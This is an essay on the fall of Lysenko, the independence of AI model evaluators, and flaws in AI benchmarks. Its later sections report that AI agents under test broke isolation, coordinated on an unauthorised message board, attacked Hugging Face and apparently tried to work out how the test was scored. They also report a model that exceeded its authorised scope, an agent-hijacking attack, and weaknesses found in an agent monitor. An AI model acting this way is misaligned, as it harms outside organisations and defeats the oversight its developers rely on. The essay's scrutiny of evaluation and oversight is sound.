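By 1965, the staff had been recording this information for a decade in a village close to Moscow, while Lysenko advised the head of the government. The ministry could have asked for the herd books at any time during that decade.

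### Evidence, patrons and indispensable scientists

Three explanations for Lysenko's fall are common. Scientists tend to stress the evidence that had accumulated against him. Historians of Soviet politics point to Khrushchev's removal. Others credit the physicists, whom the state needed for its weapons and could not easily punish. These explanations lead to different predictions about the main turning points.

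| | Growing evidence | Loss of the patron | Pressure from physicists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956: Lysenko loses the presidency | Fits | Fits poorly, since Khrushchev favoured him | Fits |
| 1958–59: the authorities attack his critics | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |
| June 1964: the Academy rejects Nuzhdin | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| October 1964 to 1965: Lysenko loses his institute | Does not explain the date | Fits | Does not explain the date |

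Lysenko's position became stronger in 1958 and 1961, when the case against him was better than it had ever been, so the evidence did not decide when he fell. The best practical evidence, Petr Konstantinov's trials of vernalization, was 20 years old when Lysenko resigned in 1956 and nearly 30 when he lost his institute.

The physicists had at least as much influence in 1959 as in 1955. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in October 1957, and its leaders were very proud of their scientists. Yet the physicists could not save the *Botanicheskii zhurnal* or Dubinin's directorship. They got results where they already had some control, by sheltering geneticists in their own institutes and voting in their own academy.

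Khrushchev's support fits the dates best, especially if it counted for less in 1955, when he still had rivals. But losing a patron was not enough by itself to end Lysenko's hold. Lysenko lost one when Stalin died in March 1953, and found another within a year or two. In 1964 he found no replacement for Khrushchev, although the new leaders, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, also faced poor harvests and might have welcomed a quick remedy.

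The difference in 1964 was probably that the new leaders had other scientists to turn to. In 1953 geneticists had almost no laboratories and could not openly contradict Lysenko. Eleven years later they had an institute in Novosibirsk, a textbook and the open support of the country's most honoured physicists, and the Academy had just rejected Lysenko's candidate. Any leader who backed Lysenko would have had to oppose them all for the sake of a man closely linked with Khrushchev. The evidence and the physicists' support could not remove Khrushchev, but they seem to have determined what happened once he had gone.

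This explanation relies heavily on one comparison, between 1953 and 1964, and other things had also changed between those years. Brezhnev preferred a quiet life to campaigns and was willing to spend far more than Khrushchev on fertiliser and machinery.

### Followers who stayed in office

The new leaders removed Lysenko from power but held no equivalent of the August 1948 session. He remained an academician and kept working at Gorki Leninskie until he died in 1976. Lobanov returned as president of VASKhNIL in 1965 and stayed until 1978. Aleksandrov says Lobanov did nothing to help the science recover. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, Lysenko's supporters still ran departments and faculties and trained students at agricultural colleges and even several universities.

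There were reasons to leave people who had done well under Lysenko in their posts. Mass dismissals would have repeated the methods of 1948, many of these people could teach botany or animal care competently, and the government lacked geneticists to replace them. But keeping them meant that they often appointed the new lecturers in plant breeding.

Genetics in the Academy recovered faster. In 1966 Dubinin became director of a new Institute of General Genetics, which took the place of Lysenko's.

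Soviet biology had missed many advances in the meantime. Borinskaya and colleagues write that Lysenko's side imposed research standards that were at least half a century old. Aleksandrov remembers that in the mid-1950s Soviet biologists hardly used electron microscopes, radioactive tracers or X-ray analysis of molecules, which were transforming biology abroad. Lysenko cannot be blamed for all of this, because Soviet chemists and doctors also complained about poor instruments and a lack of foreign journals, and few countries kept up with molecular biology in those years.

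Lysenko's effect on education is easier to trace. Fifteen years passed between the 1948 session and Lobashev's textbook. A biologist who learned Lysenko's theory of heredity and graduated in 1960 at 23 would have turned 60 in 1997.

### The ban on criticism

After a brief period of open criticism, the authorities discouraged further discussion of Lysenko. Borinskaya and colleagues write that this unwritten ban lasted until the mid-1980s. The biochemist Zhores Medvedev had written a history of the affair that circulated in typescript. He published it in the United States in 1969 and lost his job. In 1970 the authorities held him in a psychiatric hospital for 19 days, until protests from Sakharov, Kapitsa and others secured his release. In 1973 they revoked his citizenship while he was working in London.

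The Party protected Lysenko's reputation even after dropping him, because a full history of Lysenko would have exposed the role of its own leaders and officials. Stalin had edited the 1948 address, the Central Committee had approved it, and many of the officials who had carried out the orders were still in office.

The 1955 letter had asked for a public statement that the 1948 address was not a Party directive. *Pravda* printed the letter, slightly shortened, on 13 January 1989, when most of its signatories were dead.

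### Lysenko's new defenders

Since the early 2000s some Russian writers have tried to restore Lysenko's reputation, and two books published in 2014 drew particular attention. One was *Two Worlds, Two Ideologies* by Pyotr Kononkov, a vegetable specialist who had studied under Lysenko and took the title from a phrase in the 1948 address. Borinskaya and colleagues report that he presented Lysenko as an Orthodox patriot who had saved the country from famine, and called geneticists national traitors. A Russian culture ministry programme helped pay for the book.

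The other was *Неизвестный Лысенко*, by Lev Zhivotovsky of the Institute of General Genetics, which had replaced Lysenko's own institute. He makes a more serious case, arguing that since the 1960s writers have used Lysenko as a symbol of Soviet despotism and have ignored his discoveries or credited them to others. He also asks how an ignorant man could have led agricultural research for more than 25 years in a country whose science was among the best in the world.

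Lysenko did useful early work on how cold affects plants, which popular accounts often leave out. But his long career is poor evidence of scientific ability, because Stalin, Khrushchev and the Central Committee decided who led agricultural research.

A third defender, the entomologist Anatoly Shatalkin, accepts that the 1948 session was destructive, but blames Party ideologists, British and American scientists and the US State Department for setting the two sides against each other. Stalin's October 1947 letter to Lysenko and his handwritten changes to Lysenko's address make this very hard to believe.

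Borinskaya and colleagues connect the revival with nostalgia for Stalin, anti-Western politics and the declining status of science. They also point out that all these authors learned biology from textbooks by Lysenko's followers and began their careers in institutes his followers controlled. That background may explain their opinions but does not refute them, and plenty of biologists with the same schooling disagree. Most Russian scientists regard the doctrine as dead, but a milder form of respect for Lysenko has spread more widely. *Академик Трофим Лысенко* (2023), a profile in the journal of a Moscow law university, appeared under the heading "Scientific heritage" and introduced him as the founder of a scientific school.

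### Epigenetics

Zhivotovsky and others also claim that Lysenko pioneered epigenetics, the study of lasting changes in how genes work that do not alter the DNA sequence. A cell can switch a gene on or off by attaching small chemical groups to its DNA or to the proteins the DNA is wound around. When the cell divides, its daughter cells often keep the setting, and in some cases a plant or animal passes it to its offspring.

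A mutant form of toadflax, a common wild flower, counts against a strict version of the old view that only genes can be inherited. The mutant has symmetrical flowers, and Linnaeus described it in the 1740s. In 1999 Pilar Cubas, Coral Vincent and Enrico Coen showed that the DNA sequence of the gene responsible was normal. Chemical groups had silenced the gene, and the plants passed the silencing on through their seed, though it sometimes wore off.

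The American historian Loren Graham answered Lysenko's defenders in *Lysenko's Ghost* (2016). He accepts that organisms can sometimes inherit acquired changes, but argues that Lysenko deserves no credit for the idea, because people had believed it for more than two thousand years before him. Lysenko also did not support it with experiments that others could repeat. He denied that genes exist, whereas epigenetics is the study of how cells control genes.

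Russian geneticists reacted angrily to Zhivotovsky's book. Sergei Inge-Vechtomov, who had taught genetics in Leningrad for decades, said that after reading it he wanted to wash his hands. Their more useful objections concern his account of the science. Zhivotovsky wrote that geneticists of the 1920s and early 1930s thought genes fixed all of an organism's traits and the environment merely fed it. Borinskaya and colleagues reply that Muller's X-ray experiments had shown by 1926 that the environment could alter heredity. Geneticists did deny that the environment alters heredity in the direction the organism needs.

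Vernalization offers the best test, because it turned out to be epigenetic. In thale cress, the small weed that plant geneticists use most, a gene called *FLC* blocks flowering. Weeks of cold cause the plant's cells to pack the gene into a form they cannot read, and it stays packed after the weather warms, so the plant can flower in spring. If the plant passed this packed state on through its seed, its offspring would flower without any cold, as Lysenko claimed for wheat.

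Cold switches off the gene *FLC*, but the plant switches it back on as it forms the seed, so its offspring do not normally inherit the effect. In 2014 Pedro Crevillén and colleagues found a mutant in which this reset partly fails, and some of its offspring kept part of the effect of their parent's cold spell. Inheritance of the kind Lysenko described is therefore chemically possible, but normal plants have a mechanism that prevents it. Wheat responds to cold through different genes, but each new generation also starts without the effect, so farmers who want winter wheat to flower after a spring sowing still have to chill the seed every year.

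## Who funds, appoints and admits the evaluators of AI

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff test what the model can do and how it behaves. They may check whether it could help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon, and whether it does things nobody asked it to do. Depending on the results, the company can add safeguards or postpone the release. Outsiders also run such tests, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that they bring specialist knowledge and can think of new ways to probe a system.

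An independent evaluator is a person or body that tests an AI system and reaches a verdict without depending on its developer. In the Soviet Union, Lysenko's patrons and followers came to control most of the posts from which a critic could have tested his claims. That is a reason to ask who appoints an evaluator of AI, who pays it, who gives it access to the system, who can dismiss it, and who has to act on its findings.

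### The main evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department. The US equivalent is in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The European Commission enforces the EU's rules on large AI models through its AI Office.

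METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, is probably the best-known private evaluator. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is due to evaluate models for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A California transparency act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to using outside assessors but does not require them to hire any.

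| Evaluator | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can dismiss it | Who must act on its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | UK government | UK taxpayers | Developers, by agreement | UK government | Nobody |
| CAISSI | US government | US taxpayers | Developers, by agreement | US government | Nobody |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Developers, who risk a fine if they refuse | European Commission | The developer, if the Commission orders it |
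| METR | The developer invites it | Mostly foundations and private donors | The developer | The developer can end the arrangement | Nobody |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nobody |
| Assessors under California's act | The developer, if it wants any | Not specified | The developer | The developer | Nobody, though the developer must report how far they took part |

### Access by agreement

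In 2023 leading AI companies pledged to let the British institute test their models. Haven (2024) reports in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024, but that it was unclear whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had given access to any model before release. OpenAI gave pre-release access later that year, on its own timetable, and in December the British and American institutes published a joint test of its o1 model.

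OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both bodies as voluntary and gives an example of what they achieved. In July 2025, staff at the US centre found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The holes at first seemed useless to an attacker, but when the staff combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

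OpenAI had an interest in fixing those security holes, since a product that thieves can break into loses customers. Voluntary testing works less reliably when fixing the problem means delaying a profitable model.

By May 2026 the five leading American developers all had agreements with the US centre, then called CAISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It said developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the underlying model could do. But CAISI could not require changes, and it described the purpose of the agreements as "voluntary product improvements".

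### The US centre and the White House

In April 2026 the administration pushed out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and given up shares in Anthropic to take the job. Tom's Hardware, citing *The Washington Post*, says White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

An evaluator's links with a company it tests are a fair concern. But the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. So it is hard to know whether officials wanted a more independent director or one with no connection to a company they disliked.

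Burns's successor resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the head of the centre's parent institute is also the centre's acting director, and that the centre's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August. That month the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had still not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

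In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that officials might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

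Both sides have a point. The Soviet variety trials also grew but lost their independence when the agriculture commissariat took them over in 1937. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered the US centre's findings, but such evidence would be hard to find now that the centre has stopped publishing them.

### What the EU can order

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Through the AI Office, the Commission can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

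These powers are the best evidence that developers don't control all their evaluators. But by the end of 2026 the Commission had held them for only a few months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them. It must also promote Europe's AI industry, which gives it a reason to be lenient with developers.

The AI Office also buys some of its expertise, and has contracted METR to advise it on assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Using an outside specialist is sensible, but METR relies on developers' cooperation for much of its access to their models, so its advice partly depends on the companies the Commission regulates.

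### Payment and choice

METR takes money from foundations, private donors and the British institute, but none from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept large amounts of free credits for running the companies' models. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the suppliers and says METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That would probably be enough to replace the free credits for released models, but METR cannot buy access to unreleased ones.

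Another auditor, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has a similar rule. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Google DeepMind. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, said it had taken no payment for its audit of DeepMind.

A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators inside a company should have no other significant business with it. Anthropic has been less strict. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's conditions for outside evaluators include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly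 for Faculty's work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

Anthropic compares its evaluators with the bank examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. American national banks pay fees that fund their regulator, but the regulator chooses the examiners.

Letting a developer choose its evaluator can bias the result even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators differ in strictness, and their estimates of some risk are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The lowest of the five estimates will on average be about 11.6 points too low. A developer that knows from earlier reports which evaluator is the most lenient, and always hires that one, will get a flattering estimate. Choosing the evaluator by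 lot would remove this bias.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested something close to this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, when 59 per cent did. For other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some measurements repeated. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less.

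The Gujarat researchers changed several things at once, so their results, published in 2013, do not show how much the common fund contributed. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much simpler than judging an AI model. But the experiment supports an idea Brundage has raised, that AI companies should pay for audits through pooled funding.

### The pledges on embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. The promises followed incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

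Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish when negotiating terms with them, because the companies feared leaks of trade secrets, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

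| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | More limited | Selected models, training data and records, and some researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Needs Anthropic's approval | Two reports |
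| Redactions | Only in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly | Not specified | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

Anthropic has largely kept its promise with METR, though it withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries about the design leaking because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom so far.

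OpenAI's agreements are harder to reconcile with Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors get "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on the evaluation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of an employee's.

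He also quotes Apollo's terms, under which it will examine whether training encouraged OpenAI's models to work secretly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice if they did. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, whereas Soviet officials reading the returned vernalization questionnaires could not tell.

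METR's record suggests that developers do not simply pick the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic concluded in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR its widest access five months later. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, publicly reported several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR the next month.

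Outside evaluators' access had already been improving before the September pledges. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations had received.

### The accord and decisions to hold models back

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes a one-page text in which the companies commit to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, an outside audit and a review by the board. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* adds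 that the companies promised to try to keep their systems from hacking others.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and according to ABC News his administration has not said how it will monitor the companies' compliance. The accord still had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its agreements with the four evaluators.

A company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it wants. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that the original policy had consisted of unilateral commitments. Anthropic had a reason for the change, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. But no outside evaluator could hold Anthropic to the old promise or prevent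 it from writing a new one.

OpenAI later showed that a company can hold a model back without such a promise. In late September it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters, which cited *The Wall Street Journal*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was correction in the full sense, since managers acted on the test results at a commercial cost. But OpenAI made the decision itself, and outsiders could not have stopped it from releasing the model.

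A 2024 California bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed the transparency act that passed in 2025, which did not require outside audits. By the autumn of 2026, all four companies had agreed to outside audits in the White House accord, though on terms they largely set themselves.

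### Research on capture

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 conference paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and funding research. The paper reports 249 instances of these methods in 100 news articles.

Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the researchers had shared among themselves and chosen for its focus on regulation and industry narratives. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. To select them, the researchers started with 24,629 search results, kept only Reuters reports, filtered the titles by keyword and relevance, and sampled from the remaining 181. Two people read each article separately. They identified exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, some of the same in 44 and none of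 the same in 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

The initial disagreement shows how much judgement the categories require. The choice of articles also affects the results, since lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' own collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. The list is also broad enough to include breaking copyright law and exaggerating what a product can do, neither of which puts a company in control of its regulator.

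Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs. Their count shows that journalists often report these kinds of behaviour, but it cannot show whether AI regulation is more captured than, say, drug regulation, because they did not apply the method to another industry.

Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, focuses more on the researchers who supply the evidence. She cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88 per cent of AI faculty had at some point worked for or received money from large technology companies. The figure counts brief jobs from many years earlier as well as major grants, so it overstates current dependence. But it suggests how hard it would be to staff a regulator with experts who have never had a link to the industry.

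### Fear, rivals and expertise

Writers on all political sides now use "Lysenkoism" as an accusation. *"Make America Healthy Again" will make the world sicker* (Grimes, 2025) applies it to US health policy under Robert F. Kennedy Jr, and some conservatives apply it to climate science.

Critics of AI companies do not risk a labour camp, but employees can lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account, and the public evidence does not settle who is right. Even so, a colleague unsure what the company allows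 might decide to tell evaluators less.

In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to punish people who publicly raise concerns about risk. Six withheld their names. California's transparency act has since given some employees legal protection against retaliation.

Critics of an AI company also have more places to take a complaint than Konstantinov did. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The EU can investigate OpenAI under EU law, and competitors can hire people OpenAI has dismissed. Soviet geneticists had no court that could overrule the Central Committee, whereas a US federal judge called the Pentagon's action against Anthropic "Orwellian".

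Soviet critics were better off than evaluators of AI only in their access to what they wanted to test. An agronomist who doubted vernalization needed only wheat, water, a cold shed and a few plots to test it, and Lysenko could not deny him these. An evaluator who doubts a company's claims about an unreleased model needs the company's permission to run it, and often its engineers' help to understand the results. The companies employ many of the people best able to judge such a model and can pay far more than a public body with a budget of $10 million a year.

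The herd books at Lysenko's farm are a closer match, since inspectors could use them only after Khrushchev fell. METR's staff can now read much of the equivalent material at Anthropic while the company is still building its models, but Anthropic chose to grant this access and could withdraw it.

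## Who produces the test results for AI systems

The farms that answered Lysenko's questionnaires measured their own results and chose what to report, and nobody else could repeat the comparison. Published results about AI systems vary widely on these points. Some come from a company's private records, and others from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that people use to compare models.

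### Figures from a company's own records

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models "lead" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale used, which came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second highest, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic used its own models to rate internal records, including Slack messages.

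Outsiders could read the definitions of the levels, but they could not see the records, draw a different sample or have people rate the same tasks. More than 90 per cent of the work was rated either "leads" or the level below it, where AI works under close direction, so the line between the two matters a lot. If the models rated a tenth of the lower level's tasks too highly, the true share that Claude led was about 19 per cent. A constant error of that kind would have inflated the February figure too, so it probably does not explain the rise.

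It is also unclear whether Anthropic would prefer the number to be too high or too low. A high figure may impress investors, but it also supports the case for regulating the company. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company plans to have outside evaluators monitor its key metrics. The evaluators could themselves re-rate a sample of the tasks.

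Anthropic argued in June that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. METR had difficulty measuring a related effect from outside. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes randomised trials of how AI affects the speed of experienced programmers. Models from early 2025 slowed them down, while newer ones seemed to speed them up. But some programmers refused to take part in the second trial, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to make the work much faster. As with the Soviet farms, cases were missing for a reason connected with the result. METR, however, knew the reason, reported that the true gain was probably larger than it had measured, and called its own method unreliable.

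Developers also decide whether their models are dangerous. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines the levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards and judges when a model has reached one. In September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. The result was inconvenient for OpenAI, which then had to restrict access to some of what the model could do. Outsiders would struggle to check it, because the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests and testers need the kind of special access that the British and American government centres have negotiated.

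### Faults in two coding benchmarks

A public benchmark should be easier to trust, because anyone can run it. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the model has to fix a fault in a program so that the program passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had removed bad problems from an older collection.

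Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many bad problems remained. The company had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these problems. In one, a correct repair would fail unless it included a function whose name the description never mentioned.

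That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If no model could fairly solve them, the highest score a model could fairly get was about 84 per cent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the previous six months, which left little room for real progress. OpenAI also found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce the original repairs or the exact wording of some problems, evidently because this material was in their training data.

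OpenAI audited only problems that its own model tended to fail, so it was bound to find mostly errors that made models look worse than they were. Errors that made models look better would be among the solutions that passed. METR examined passing solutions in March 2026 and found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which it then audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the tasks that an automatic filter had marked as suspect. In one, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as broken. In the other, engineers identified 249, with five reviewing each task. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks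 were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

By then the best models were passing 80.3 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, the sound tasks could have contributed at most 70 points, and at least 10 points came from broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair passed. In others, a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the answer before.

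OpenAI writes that it uses evaluation results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, so flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case that a model is safe. It does not name any decision that these two benchmarks affected.

### Secret questions

A benchmark's makers can keep the questions secret so that models don't learn the answers, but then very few outsiders can check them for mistakes. One example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI began using in late 2024. In a notice of 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

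Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42 per cent of the benchmark's problems had errors. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, of which only 12 are public. It released the new version on 12 June, after people had checked the flagged errors. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, so it was better placed than its competitors to notice the mistakes.

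Epoch AI has since built a benchmark from 68 problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the scoring does not depend on a hidden answer or on grading by another model. Translating a problem into Lean can still introduce mistakes. Epoch AI used AI to translate 18 of the 68 problems and is looking for experts to review those translations.

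Epoch also points out that nobody knows how many Erdős problems people had already tried to solve with AI, or which models and how much computing they used. If people announce only their successes, a list of solved problems cannot show how often AI fails.

### Choices that change the score

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's results on about 230 tasks:

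chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation also penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat. A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, and a flat curve can match that only by crossing the 50 per cent mark at a longer task length. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. METR does not say in the note who found the mistake. It had introduced the method a year earlier, so the mistake may have lasted that long.

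METR then tried other reasonable methods of calculation. One counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was better than the real one. Removing the model's occasional failures on very easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. The length of task it could complete 80 per cent of the time nearly doubled, from 1.2 hours to 2.1. That length is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), where *h* is the horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, which rose from 0.6 to 0.95.

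When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to just over 7 hours. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained the model on those tasks, and Anthropic said it had not. METR also ran its own simple checks and found no sign of memorisation. METR thinks the scores are genuine, but only Anthropic could search the training data.

The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. One of the method's main authors warned in a METR (2026) note that many readers overstate the precision of the results. But METR publishes its code and data, so critics can redo the analysis. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also lists the March correction by date.

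A dispute about GPT-6 Astra concerned the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize, a foundation, tests models on unfamiliar computer games in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes a model saves. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that also preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

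OpenAI had some reason to want the second kind of test. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had objected in July, before Astra was a public product, that the official software lacked these features. But news coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which ARC Prize had tested with the standard software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the comparison to 62.7 against 7.8, still a very large improvement, and admitted that TNW had made the same mistake. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now explains both kinds of test.

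### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems that had ended three days earlier. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face had therefore reported the attack before OpenAI traced it, and had not needed OpenAI's permission to examine its own systems.

OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could hardly have learned this from its own records, and METR presumably needed OpenAI's records to find it.

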